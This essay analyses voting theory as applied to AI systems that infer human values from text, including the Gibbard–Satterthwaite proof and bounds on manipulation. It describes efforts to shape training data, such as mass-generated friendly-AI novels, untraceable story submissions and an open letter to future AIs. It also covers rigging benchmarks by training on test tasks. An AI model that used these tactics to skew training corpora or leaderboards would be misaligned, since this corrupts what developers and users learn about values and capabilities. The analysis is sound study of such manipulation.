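# Strategy-proofness and its limits when human values are inferred from text

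## Inferring values from text that authors can shape

A rule that combines several people's reports into one result is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they like better by reporting something false, whatever the others report. Economists and political theorists developed the idea for elections and auctions, where a report is a ranking or a bid. It is harder to apply when the reports are ordinary writing, such as essays, novels and forum posts, from which an AI system tries to infer what people value.

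The corpus is the body of texts from which the system infers values. An author is the person or organisation behind one or more of those texts, even if the texts appear under several names. An aggregation rule is any procedure that takes the corpus as input and produces a description of human values, from averaging five numbers to training a language model on a trillion words.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

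The best-known proposal for letting a machine find out what people value is older than large language models. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the builders of a superintelligent machine should give it the task of acting on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

Yudkowsky starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Fred has decided on box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

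To extend the procedure from Fred to everybody, the machine models each mind in as much detail as the job needs. It then works out how that mind would change if its owner knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up farther in the company of others. Some extrapolations vary widely because they depend on chance or on decisions nobody has made yet, which Yudkowsky calls "spread", and some contradict themselves, which he calls "muddle". The machine acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. If all the extrapolations vary widely, it should stop and fail visibly rather than guess. Any output is still a first draft, because the procedure's main use is to ask what procedure humanity would want in its place.

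Yudkowsky's rules for agreement count the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them. A minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity can lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent, and he wanted it to be easier to block an action than to win approval for one. Two days later he reclassified these rules as optional additions that the first version might not need, but he left both opinions in the essay. Such rules make sense for a machine that can measure how strongly people feel. If it has to infer this from text, an author gains influence by sounding fervent and settled, and probably gains most by sounding fervently opposed.

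Yudkowsky's original proposal had less of this problem because it would have used a complete readout of each person's brain, or an approximate model of their mind, rather than text. When a correspondent asked whether he meant to treat the wishes of living and dead humans as a data set and extend the trends, he replied that he was thinking of a detailed model of every individual.

Text is used because nobody has readouts of eight billion brains, whereas AI companies have much of the public internet and already train models on it. Yudkowsky allowed that very crude modelling, from very little information, might get some aspects right. But text can miss motives that a brain readout would reveal. In another of his examples, Fred says that he has decided to kill Steve because Steve hurts people. A machine that can look inside Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve, that his stated reason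 is a rationalisation, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody, while a machine that has only Fred's letters finds only the rationalisation.

Yudkowsky mentions manipulation in the last paragraph of the essay. He writes that he would enjoy knowing that the extrapolation took his own choices into account, though not in a way that would tempt him to "manipulate my extrapolated vote". Manipulation is a minor concern for a machine that reads brains, but it is most of the difficulty for one that reads text.

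### Why a text is not a ballot

A ballot counts because the rules of the election give it force. Each voter gets one, and it carries the same weight whether or not the voter is sincere and however strongly they prefer their choice. A text, by contrast, matters to a system that infers values only to the extent that it indicates what somebody values.

So a text can count against its own thesis. For example, a laboured defence of a policy may mostly show what the author's employer likes. Texts with no moral thesis, such as a will or a recipe with a note of concern for the hens, can be strong evidence of what their writers value. If a woman writes a second million words, the system learns more about her but still counts her as one person.

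Even a very clever AI system needs this kind of evidence. One correspondent worried that the extrapolated majority might violate rights he thought inalienable. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would have to ask the correspondent, because his perception of such a right "isn't recorded anywhere else".

Once authors know that a system will infer their values from their writing and act on what it finds, an essay is both evidence of what its author believes and a strategic move. The corpus then begins to resemble an election with no voter register and no limit on how many ballots each person can cast.

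### Authors who write for AI readers

Some authors already write with their influence on language models in mind. In *You Should Write More Online*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people who stop writing in public erase their facts, values, preferences and goals from the future, meaning from language models. He would pay to have his website in training corpora. He also thinks that early text may matter most, since later models may learn largely from material that earlier models generated, and early text can change the course of that process. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* quotes him describing writing as "voting on the future of the shoggoth", using a common nickname for a language model that comes from a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.

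In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, the economist Cowen (2025) gives more worldly reasons for writing with AI models in mind. He expects many more people to take their questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine, so an author who persuades the models even slightly gains influence over the people who consult them. He also recommends being nice to the models. Humans tend to cite those who cite them, and he conjectures that models may return favours too, since they learned from human writing. He advises anyone who hopes for intellectual immortality to record what upsets them and what they treasure.

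The "Epistle to the Successor", which Chakrabarti (2025) adapted from a 2023 letter by James Miller and three co-authors, is an open letter that asks future AI systems to spare humanity. It states that its authors want it to end up in training data. The letter appeals to the machine's own interests, arguing that keeping humans alive may take fewer resources than wiping them out and resurrecting them later, that other powerful agents may judge the machine by how it treated its makers, and that the machine may be inside a simulation that tests how it treats them. Chakrabarti concedes that the attempt is probably quixotic.

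The website *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve* combines a competition with a text generator. A visitor describes a scene in which an AI system protects animals, digital minds or other beings that might be sentient. Software turns the description into an essay or story, and the organisers publish it on the open web "to shape AI training data". They ask for concrete cases and real moral difficulty, and say that nuance matters more than conclusions. They also tell contributors not to mention training data, AI influence or the project in the piece.

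In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook guessed that training sets hold about 700 million words of fiction in which an AI misbehaves and 300 million in which it doesn't. Existing models could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so he estimated that doubling the friendly fiction would cost about $7,000. The additional 300 million words would fill 3,000 such books, at a little over two dollars each.

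Silverbook then carried out the plan, announcing in *Silicon Morality Plays* that five thousand novels were finished, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion who does not turn evil. For roughly the first two thousand plots, he had chatbots outline popular fiction in the public domain. He took the other three thousand from an existing collection of plot summaries. Researchers have begun to measure whether text like this changes the models trained on it.

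Nobody knows whether such influence lasts. According to The American Scholar, it might compound, with each new model amplifying the arguments that persuaded the last one, or it might weaken as models come to reason for themselves. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told the magazine that whatever influence remained in the second case seemed "rather uninspiring" to him.

### A dilemma about averaging

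In *Writing For The AIs* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), Scott Alexander questions whether writing can influence what future AI systems value. He thinks a good essay in favour of atheism probably wouldn't make systems trained on it lean towards atheism, because companies will train their models to stay neutral on religion whatever the corpus contains. If companies don't do this, or a system overcomes that training, he sees two possibilities. A system that takes a weighted average of everything written about religion would barely register one essay among millennia of text, and only the few people who follow Silverbook and publish 5,000 novels would shift the average. A superintelligence that thinks the question through for itself would get far beyond anything his essay could add. Writing for AI readers therefore works only if there is some middle ground between averaging and independent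 reasoning, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would provide it.

This argument is strong for religion but weaker for values. Enough thought might make other people's essays on the existence of God redundant, but it can't replace evidence about what a particular person values. A superintelligence could think for a thousand years and still not know whether a certain farmer would accept more expensive eggs in exchange for better-kept hens, unless it had some information about that farmer. So even a system that thinks for itself can still use honest writing about what people want. But the more it depends on texts to learn what people value, the more an author can gain by planting false ones.

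On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines an AI system with just enough built-in morality to poll people, leaving the important questions to all humans, living and dead. He then wonders whether a writing career is the best way to cast a vote, when a short list of moral opinions might do. A list would be easier to aggregate but also easier to fake, because it takes a minute to write, while a consistent body of work used to take decades. Now that AI can generate a novel for two dollars, requiring a body of work gives much less protection against faking.

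### Three acts and three kinds of author

Alexander is uneasy about even honest attempts to shift an AI system's values. An AI would already need basic values, such as fairness, before it could poll anyone properly, and he doubts that he should press his more particular tastes on his descendants. His concern is reasonable for influence in general, but it is too broad for deciding what an aggregation rule should guard against, because "writing to influence an AI" covers quite different kinds of acts.

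An author who sincerely sets out what they value and why, hoping to persuade, does not count as manipulating here, even if they say outright that they want to influence the output. The text is true evidence about its author, and a rule that discounted all persuasive writing would throw out much of what people have written about values. Yudkowsky explicitly includes moral argument in what his procedure would extrapolate. The "Epistle to the Successor" is a clear case of open argument.

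An author may instead misstate their values by exaggerating, hiding or inventing a view. Following Cowen's advice to be nice to the models is harmless if the author is sincere, but otherwise it misstates their values.

The remaining act, multiplying texts, requires no lie about values. Silverbook presumably does want AI systems to be kind, but a system that counts texts will mistake his five thousand novels for a widespread sentiment. He announced the project under his own name, so a careful system could trace the novels back to him. The animal stories are harder to trace because a rule forbids mentioning the project in them. Someone who cares about animals could submit thirty stories without misstating their values, and nothing in the stories would show that they came from the same person.

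Multiplying texts is not always easy to distinguish from ordinary writing. A columnist who defends the same cause every week also produces many texts with one message, but this doesn't count as multiplying if she signs them and would have written them even if no system were inferring values from them. From here on, "manipulation" refers only to misstating and multiplying.

Authors come in three kinds. A sincere author writes what they believe and value, even when arguing for it. Sincere authors can still be wrong, as Fred was about box A.

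A strategic author misstates their values, or produces extra texts, when this brings the output closer to what they want. If a rule makes both tactics useless, a strategic author has no reason to write differently from a sincere one, so the system doesn't have to detect liars. Some rules achieve this, but they have drawbacks.

An analyst who treats an author as adversarial assumes the author will write whatever text most damages the output, regardless of what the author values. Few real authors may behave this way, but the assumption is useful when nobody knows what the authors want, because a limit on the damage from the worst possible text also applies to every other text. Strategy-proofness only removes the gain from lying, so it will not stop an author who lies for some other reason.

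### Five authors and one number

In a simple example, five authors differ on how much weight an AI system should give to animal welfare, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Each wants the output to be close to their own answer, so the author whose answer is 6 prefers 5 to 4 and 7 to 9.

Each of them publishes an essay instead of submitting a number. The system reads the essays, estimates each author's position, and outputs a single number. This makes the system's task easier than it would be in practice, since real essays seldom reveal a position so exactly and real corpora seldom reveal how many people wrote them.

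The author at 9 can make the best honest case for 9, exaggerate by writing as though she believed in 10, the top of the scale, or publish forty essays for 9 under forty names. The author at 2 has the same choices, but can exaggerate downward by up to two points. The authors in the middle can exaggerate in either direction. An adversary in any of the five positions would ignore their own number and write whatever spoiled the result.

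The system's input is the essays, not the authors' honest answers. If the author whose honest answer is 9 writes convincingly as if it were 10, the corpus looks exactly like one written by five sincere authors, one of whose answers is 10.

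## Gibbard's theorem applied to a corpus

The aggregation rule determines whether the author at 9 gains anything by writing as though she believed in 10. Under a strategy-proof rule, nobody can gain by lying. The exact definition is simplest for rules that take rankings as input, so we start with rankings and return to essays afterwards.

### A definition and nine authors

Suppose n authors each rank a finite list of possible outputs from best to worst, without ties. The outputs might be moral principles, one of which the system will adopt. Let Rᵢ be author i's true ranking, R the list of all the true rankings (a "profile"), and f(R) the output of the rule f when everybody reports truthfully. If author i instead reports a false ranking R′ᵢ and the others still report their true rankings R₋ᵢ, the output is f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ). In *Arrow’s theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, Reny (2001)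 defines f as strategy-proof if, for every author i, profile R and false report R′ᵢ, the output f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) either equals f(R) or ranks below it in Rᵢ.

The word "every" makes this condition strict. A rule is manipulable if even one author in one profile can get an outcome she prefers by lying, however well the rule works elsewhere.

Suppose nine authors rank three principles, A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C, four rank them B, A, C, and the ninth ranks them C, B, A. The system adopts the principle that most authors put first and breaks ties in favour of the earlier letter. If everyone writes sincerely, A and B have four supporters each, C has one, and the tie-break selects A, the ninth author's last choice. If she writes in support of B instead, B wins by five to four and she gets her second choice.

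Switching to the Borda count, which uses the whole ranking instead of only first places, shifts the incentive to lie from the ninth author to others. Here, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. Sincere reports give B 13 points, A 12 and C 2, so the ninth author gets B without lying. But any author who ranks A, B, C can report A, C, B instead. This takes a point from B, so A and B tie at 12 and A wins.

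Another repair is to drop the principle with the fewest first places and transfer its supporters to their next choice. This works for these nine authors, since C drops out, the ninth author's support passes to B, and nobody can do better by lying. It fails for a slightly different nine, in which four rank the principles A, B, C; two rank them B, A, C; and three rank them C, B, A. If all are sincere, B drops out, its supporters pass to A, and A beats C by six to three. But if one of the three authors who favour C puts B first, C drops out instead and B beats A by five to four, a result that author prefers.

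### The theorem for rankings

Years before anyone had a proof, people suspected that this search for a better rule would never end. *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009) recounts that Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote in 1961 that a voting procedure in which insincere voting never benefits the voter seemed unlikely to exist. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved them right in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

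The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that take a ranking from each author and return one winning output. If authors may hold any ranking, and at least three outputs can each win under some combination of rankings, then every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial, meaning that the winner is always one fixed author's top choice among the outputs that can win.

### A proof in steps

The proof below follows Reny's, for three principles and any number of authors. The steps are the same with more principles, but the rankings are longer. We assume throughout that the rule is strategy-proof and that each of A, B and C wins for some profile.

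The main tool is a property called monotonicity. It means that if principle X is the output and authors then change their rankings, X remains the output as long as each author still ranks it above every principle they ranked it above before.

Every strategy-proof rule has this property. Suppose the authors change their rankings one at a time, without moving any option from below X to above it, and one author's change turns the output from X into Y. Her old ranking must put X above Y, because otherwise an author who truly held it would gain by reporting the new one. Since Y has not moved above X, her new ranking also puts X above Y. But then an author who truly held the new ranking would gain by reporting the old one, which brings X back, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

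The rule that counts first places lacks this property. When the ninth author changes her ranking from C, B, A to B, C, A, she still ranks principle A last, but A stops winning.

Two useful facts follow from monotonicity:

- If every author puts X first, X wins. X wins for some profile, by assumption. Let every author raise X to the top and then rearrange the rest in any way. X never loses ground, so it keeps winning.
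- If A is the output and an author moves B from just below A to just above it, the new output is A or B. Suppose it were C. Undoing the swap costs C no ground, so C would have won before the swap too, and it didn't.

Suppose everyone starts with the ranking A, C, B, so A wins. In a fixed order, each author raises B one place at a time, first to A, B, C and then to B, A, C. Once everyone has done this, B is first in every ranking and wins, so the output must stop being A during some author's turn. It can't change when that author moves B from third to second, because A stays first. It must therefore change when the author swaps A and B at the top, and the new output is B. We call this author the pivot.

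The rest of the proof compares six profiles.

| Profile | Authors before the pivot | Pivot | Authors after the pivot | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| 4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |
| 5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | A |
| 6 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A |

Profiles 1 and 2 are the rankings just before and just after the pivot's swap. From profile 2 to profile 3, no one lowers B relative to any other option, so B still wins.

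Profile 4 differs from profile 3 only in that the pivot has put A back above B. By the second fact, with the letters exchanged, the output is A or B. If it were B, B would also win in profile 1, because B loses no ground between profiles 4 and 1. But A wins in profile 1, so A must win in profile 4.

Between profiles 4 and 5, no author moves an option from below A to above it, so A wins again. To reach profile 6, each author after the pivot swaps A and B, so the output must be A or B. Suppose it were B. Everyone in profile 6 ranks C above B, so the pivot could move C to the top without moving any option past B. B would then still win, even though every author ranked C first. This contradicts the first fact, so A wins in profile 6.

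In profile 6 the pivot puts A first and everyone else puts it last. In any other profile where the pivot puts A first, the others rank A at least as high as they do in profile 6. So A wins whenever the pivot puts it first, whatever the others report.

By the same argument, some author can impose B and some author can impose C. These authors and the one who can impose A must be the same person. If one author could impose A and another could impose B, a profile in which each put their own principle first would need two winners. The pivot, introduced in the proof as the author who tipped one close contest, therefore decides every contest.

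There are many other proofs. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) starts with the group of all authors, who get their way whenever they agree on a first choice. It shows that any group of two or more with this power contains a smaller group that also has it, so repeating the step leaves a single author. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) gives a computer-checkable formalisation of a derivation from Arrow's theorem, a closely related result about combining rankings.

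### From rankings to essays

Gibbard's theorem still applies when the input is text, such as novels, rather than rankings. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard 1973) proves the result for rankings as a special case of a broader result, so a system can't get around it by accepting richer messages.

His broader theorem is about game forms. A game form gives each player a set of possible actions of any kind, called strategies, and assigns one outcome to every combination of them. In Miller's encyclopedia entry *Power in Game Forms* (2007), a game form is a game with all information about the players' preferences removed. For a corpus, an author's strategies are all the texts she could write, plus the option of writing nothing, and the game form is the whole process that turns the texts into the output, including filtering and training.

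A strategy is dominant for a player if it serves her preferences at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other players do. Gibbard calls a game form straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy whatever her preferences are. A dictator is a player who can force any possible outcome by her choice of strategy. Gibbard's theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

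The result for rankings extends to essays by a short argument. Suppose a straightforward rule for texts existed, and each author had a ghostwriter who asks for her ranking and writes a text that is dominant for someone with that ranking. The rule would then turn the ghostwriters' texts into an output. No author could gain by lying to her ghostwriter, since the truth already gets her a text she can't improve on, so the whole arrangement would be a strategy-proof rule for rankings. It would also have at least three possible outputs, because every output of the original rule remains possible. If some texts produce X, suppose the authors all like X best and replace those texts, one at a time, with their ghostwriters' texts. No replacement can leave its author with anything worse than X, so the output stays X.

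By the theorem for rankings, one author dictates the ghostwritten version. She also dictates the original rule, even when the others write without ghostwriters. Suppose instead that the others' texts could produce Y when her ghostwriter is trying to get her favorite, X. If the others all liked Y best, they could switch to their ghostwriters one at a time and the outcome would still be Y. This contradicts the fact that she always gets her favorite in the ghostwritten version.

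The theorem therefore applies however long, subtle or heartfelt the messages are, and even if the system understands every text perfectly. As long as more than one author's choice of text can affect the output, some author will sometimes have no single text that serves her best whatever the others write.

Lying is harder to define for essays than for ballots. Vlek points out that a game form does not specify which strategy is honest, so someone has to add, for each author, a function from preferences to the strategy that honestly expresses them. With rankings, the function is obvious. But an author who ranks principle C first, B second and A third could honestly write an essay praising C or one attacking A. If the attack argues that even B is better than A, a system may count it as support for B. She would then have helped B win without misstating anything. For essays, Gibbard's theorem therefore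 implies only that no single text is always best for her, so she has to guess what the others will write.

Lying becomes possible again once someone specifies what a sincere author would write. For any choice of one sincere text per author and ranking, feeding those texts to the rule gives a rule that takes rankings as input. If this new rule has at least three possible outputs and no dictator, some author can sometimes get a better output by misstating their values, that is, by writing what a sincere person with other values would have written.

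### Whether a corpus meets the premises

A theorem about committees may not apply to the internet, and several premises look doubtful at first sight.

Gibbard's theorem assumes a fixed set of players, but nobody knows how many people wrote a given corpus, and new authors join every day. The set can be fixed for the moment by counting everyone now alive as a player, including the majority who write nothing, since writing nothing is also a strategy. The dead can no longer choose what to write, so their texts count as part of the rule that the living face. A person who publishes under forty names is still one player, whose strategy is the set of forty texts, so the theorem covers her too. Changing authorship and false names still cause other problems.

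The theorem also requires that the texts can bring about at least three different outputs, however many the system could describe. If a company trains its model to be neutral on religion whatever the corpus contains, as Alexander expects, the model has only one possible output on religion and nobody can manipulate it. With two possible outputs, an ordinary majority vote is strategy-proof, because voting for the output one likes less can only help that output.

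Breaking every hard question into yes-or-no questions and holding a majority vote on each does not make the whole procedure strategy-proof. Suppose five authors choose between principles A and B, and then between the winner and C. Two rank the principles A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. If all vote sincerely, A beats B by three to two and then C beats A by three to two, which is the worst result for the two authors who like A best. If one of those two votes for B in the first round, B beats A by three to two and then beats C by four to one. Each vote is strategy-proof, but together they have three possible outputs, so the theorem applies, and a description of human values contains far more than two questions.

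The premise that authors may hold any preferences looks more vulnerable, because human values are not arbitrary. Hardly anybody wants an AI system to promote misery, for example. But the theorem still applies after monstrous outputs are ruled out if three decent ones remain that the texts can bring about and that people might rank in any order. Privacy, safety and free expression are probably such a trio. More systematic limits on preferences do allow better rules, and they may be realistic in some cases, such as positions on a single scale. However, the designer has to know these limits before reading the corpus, which was supposed to reveal what people value.

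The premise that fits a corpus worst is that authors care about the output. Jane Austen did not write *Emma* to influence a language model, and most people who post recipes or reviews today are not trying to either. An opportunity to gain by lying does not change what they write. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why people may not take such an opportunity, and quotes a 2002 guide to political philosophy that calls ignorance and stupidity "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". So the theorem gives no reason to distrust most of what is already in the corpus.

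Still, manipulation takes only one author who cares about the result, and some authors already say openly that they write for AI readers. A public corpus also gives them information that a secret ballot would hide. If eight authors have published their essays, a ninth can read them all before starting her own, whereas in a secret ballot she would have to guess how the others had voted.

The remaining premise is that the process has one definite output. The trained model can count as that output, even though its answers vary from day to day, because a given corpus yields one set of weights when the training settings and random choices are held fixed. An author may be indifferent between many slightly different models, which is compatible with the theorem because Gibbard allows ties in preferences. If the random choices are not fixed before authors write, the authors face a lottery over models.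 *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) covers that case separately.

On the whole, the theorem fits a corpus better than one might expect. The main gap is that many authors have no motive to write strategically, and this gap is likely to shrink as more of them learn that AI systems read their work.

### Rules that nobody can manipulate

*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) lists every non-manipulable rule for rankings. Each rule either picks one fixed author's favourite from a fixed list of permitted outputs, or has exactly two possible outputs and extra support for an output never hurts it. If the permitted list has only one entry, the output is the same whatever anyone reports.

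Under a rule with a canonical author, the designers choose one wise person in advance, and the system follows her values and ignores everyone else's. She has no reason to lie, at least if the system reads her correctly, and nobody else has any influence to abuse. The rule is coherent, but the system learns nothing about what anyone else values. A company that writes down its model's values itself, and lets nothing in the corpus alter them, comes close to this rule with itself as the canonical author.

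The designers must choose the author without looking at the texts. If they instead let the system pick the wisest author by reading the corpus, authors can compete to look wise, and an author who can't be picked may still influence who is, for example by praising a rival whose views she can tolerate. More than one author then affects the output, so the theorem applies again.

A reader that ignores the texts altogether is just as safe from manipulation, because it outputs the same values whatever the corpus contains. But it would need some other source of information about what people value, as would the superintelligence in Alexander's dilemma that thinks everything through for itself.

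One compromise is to ignore only texts written after a certain date. Authors writing today then can't affect the output, so they can't manipulate it, but the system can still learn from everything written before the cutoff. This is probably the most useful of the degenerate rules. To work fully, though, the cutoff has to precede the first attempts to write for AI readers. The system will also never learn about values people came to hold or express later; a cutoff in 1800, for example, would have missed most of the written case against slavery.

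### How often an author can gain

One objection is that the theorem establishes very little, because it guarantees only that at least one author in at least one profile can gain by lying. If such profiles are extremely rare, a designer could accept a manipulable rule and never notice the difference.

Suppose that each of nine authors is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of A, B and C, independently of the others, and that the system adopts the principle with the most first places. Counting the cases shows that a given author can gain by lying in about 5.5 per cent of profiles, so such opportunities are not extremely rare.

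The figure falls as the number of authors grows, because the result is less often close enough for one person to change. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, note that under this rule the share of profiles in which a given voter can gain is at most on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. For a million authors, 1/√n is one in a thousand.

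Their main result covers all rules with three possible outputs. They draw a profile at random as above, then pick a random author and let her report a random ranking. Let ε measure how far the rule is from the safe ones, meaning that its output would have to change in at least a share ε of profiles to make it dictatorial or leave it with only two possible outputs. Then the random report gets her an output she prefers to the one her true ranking would give with probability at least Cε⁶/n, where n is the number of authors and C is a constant that depends on neither n nor the rule. If the rule is also neutral, meaning that it treats all outputs alike, the bound improves to C′ε²/n.

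The proof is an approximate version of an older argument. If authors rarely gain by lying, then the choice between A and B can depend only a little on where they rank C. Arrow's theorem allows complete independence from C only in dictatorships and similar degenerate cases, and a quantitative version of the theorem shows that a nearly independent rule must be nearly degenerate.

*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended this result to four or more outputs. It proved that under a neutral rule with q outputs, somebody can gain in at least a share ε²/(10⁴n³q³⁰) of profiles, where ε is the rule's distance from dictatorship alone. Mossel and Rácz then removed the neutrality condition and proved a lower bound of ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶) for any rule with k ≥ 3 outputs that is at least ε away from every rule on their list. Removing neutrality matters for AI systems because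 a developer who forbids certain outputs has built a rule that is not neutral. Mossel and Rácz give the example of a search engine in child-safe mode, which must never rank an adult page first.

These bounds are too small to be useful as numerical estimates. For nine authors, three principles and ε = 0.1, the general bound is about 1 in 10¹⁹⁷, while the count above gave one in eighteen for a single author. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they didn't try to optimise them. They wanted to know how fast the share of manipulable profiles can shrink as the numbers of authors and outputs grow. It can't shrink exponentially under any design that stays well away from dictatorship.

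A more serious weakness is the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Real values cluster, and if nine tenths of authors put A first, no single author can change the outcome. Friedgut and colleagues acknowledge that no result of this kind could hold for every distribution, because some distributions contain only profiles in which no one gains by lying.

The objection is partly right. On questions where people largely agree, an author with one text can almost never gain by lying, so designers don't need to worry about her. Most opportunities to manipulate arise on questions where opinion is nearly balanced. These are also the questions on which a system most needs evidence of what people think, since it could have predicted the answers to the others.

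### Whether finding a lie is hard

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed using computational difficulty as a defence against manipulation, since a lie that would benefit a voter is harmless if nobody can find it. Friedgut and colleagues report that the three constructed a voting rule under which finding such a lie is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time once the number of candidates is large. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved the same for single transferable vote, which is used in real elections and is related to the elimination rule above.

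The weakness of this defence is that NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases. An NP-hard problem can be intractable in a few contrived instances and easy in nearly all others.

Isaksson and colleagues quantify this worry by considering a manipulator who takes a random author's ranking, picks four neighbouring outputs in it and shuffles them. Under their assumptions, the probability that this crude method succeeds shrinks only polynomially, so a computer that can test the rule repeatedly will find a manipulation in reasonable time. They conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

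Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons not to give up on the defence: votes may be far from uniformly distributed, their theorem covered only neutral rules, and only a few voters may be able to find a manipulation easily. Mossel and Rácz have since removed the neutrality requirement, but the other two reasons still apply.

A hardness proof may reveal little about a real case, as a recent study of AI leaderboards shows. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. A developer who trains a model on a task's test data in effect bribes that voter. This differs from a voter lying on her own behalf, but the question about hardness is the same. Finding the set of tasks that rigs the ranking with the least training is NP-hard when the benchmark ranks models by Borda count.

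Using a leaderboard of 4,507 models, they then calculated how many of BIG-Bench Hard's 24 tasks a developer would need. For the median model, the answer was 22 tasks if the leaderboard ranks models by mean win rate (the average share of rivals that a model beats), 13 if it averages scores, and 12 if it takes the median score or uses pairwise majorities. These differences between rules are large and useful to know, and the hardness proof did not reveal them.

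Computational hardness probably protects a corpus even less. The ninth author didn't need to search, only to know that C couldn't win. Somebody who wants a system to care more about animals can also guess which way to exaggerate. Finer manipulation, such as finding which of a thousand possible essays would move a model furthest, does require testing, and a full test means training a large model again on a slightly different corpus. Few authors can afford that, although smaller models may serve as a rough substitute. The expense is a much greater barrier to a lone essayist than to a government or a large company.

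## Outputs other than a single winner

Since neither rarity nor computational difficulty rules out manipulation, a designer might try changing what the system outputs. A single winning principle is a crude description of human values. The system might do better by ranking many principles, listing the acceptable ones, making several connected judgments, or leaving part of the choice to chance.

Gibbard's theorem covers all of these outputs if authors may have any preferences over them, because a complete ranking can count as a single outcome. But authors are unlikely to have arbitrary preferences over rankings. An author who ranks four principles A, B, C, D is unlikely to prefer the output D, C, B, A to A, B, D, C. If every author wants the output to be as close as possible to her own ranking, there are only 24 possible patterns of preference over the 24 possible outputs, while the theorem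 allows for more than 10²³. Richer outputs might therefore permit better rules.

### Rankings of values

Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, measures how close two rankings are by the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs of principles they put in opposite orders. A rule is strategy-proof by this measure if no author can bring the output closer to her true ranking by misreporting it. The Kemeny rule, the best-known candidate, outputs the ranking with the smallest total distance to the authors' rankings. It is strategy-proof with up to three principles and suitable tie-breaking, so outputting a ranking instead of a single winner does help in small cases.

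It stops helping at four principles. Suppose five authors rank the principles, from best to worst, as ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB. The Kemeny rule outputs DABC, which agrees with the fourth author on only two of the six pairs. If she reports CBDA instead, three rankings tie for the smallest total distance, and a tie-break that favours C selects CDAB. She loses B over C but gains C over A and C over D. If the tie-break favours another letter, renaming the principles gives an equivalent example.

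Lederer's main theorem concerns rules that treat all authors alike and satisfy unanimity, which means they put X above Y whenever every author does. No such rule is strategy-proof when there are five or more principles and an even number of authors, or four principles and a number of authors divisible by four. The paper's abstract mentions only the number of principles, but the number of authors also matters, because rules with all three properties exist for four principles and three or five authors.

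A designer can't rely on these gaps, because adding one author makes an odd number even. Lederer also proves an impossibility for five or more principles and any odd number of authors from three up, using a stronger form of unanimity: if all authors, or all but one, rank X above Y, the rule must do the same. With thousands of authors, any sensible rule would meet that condition.

The requirement of equal treatment is essential, because Athanasoglou and colleagues have constructed strategy-proof rules for rankings that respect unanimity and have no dictator but treat authors unequally. Rankings are less restrictive than single winners in this respect, though this is of little use to a system meant to count everyone equally.

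Lederer found the proof by computer. With two authors and five principles there are 14,400 profiles, and a rule must assign one of 120 rankings to each. A program encodes the possible assignments as a logical formula. One set of clauses requires exactly one output per profile, and another forbids any pair of outputs that would let an author gain by changing one profile into the other. The formula has 227,880 variables and about 59 million clauses. A SAT solver, which searches for values that make such a formula true, proves in less than a minute that no such values exist. A separate run covers four authors and four principles.

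Short arguments extend these cases to more principles and more authors. A rule for six principles would yield one for five, because the system could add a dummy principle at the bottom of everybody's ranking and delete it from the output. A rule for four authors would yield one for two, because the system could count each author twice.

The readable proof for two authors and five principles fills more than 20 pages and uses strategy-proofness over 3,000 times, so few people will check it by hand. Manuel Eberl and Lederer therefore verified the whole theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every deduction against a small set of logical rules. A sceptic only needs to check that they stated the assumptions correctly.

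Lederer proves by hand a related result, that no strategy-proof rule outputs the majority's ranking whenever the majority's pairwise preferences form one. The proof covers four or more principles and nine or more authors, except for cases with 10, 12, 14 or 16 authors. It compares two profiles that differ in one author's ranking. The majority's preferences form a cycle in both, but changing one ranking in various ways produces neighbouring profiles with a clear majority ranking. Strategy-proofness then limits how far the original output can be from each author's ranking. Only one output in each profile satisfies all the limits, and these two outputs give the author whose ranking differs a reason to lie.

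### How much an author can gain

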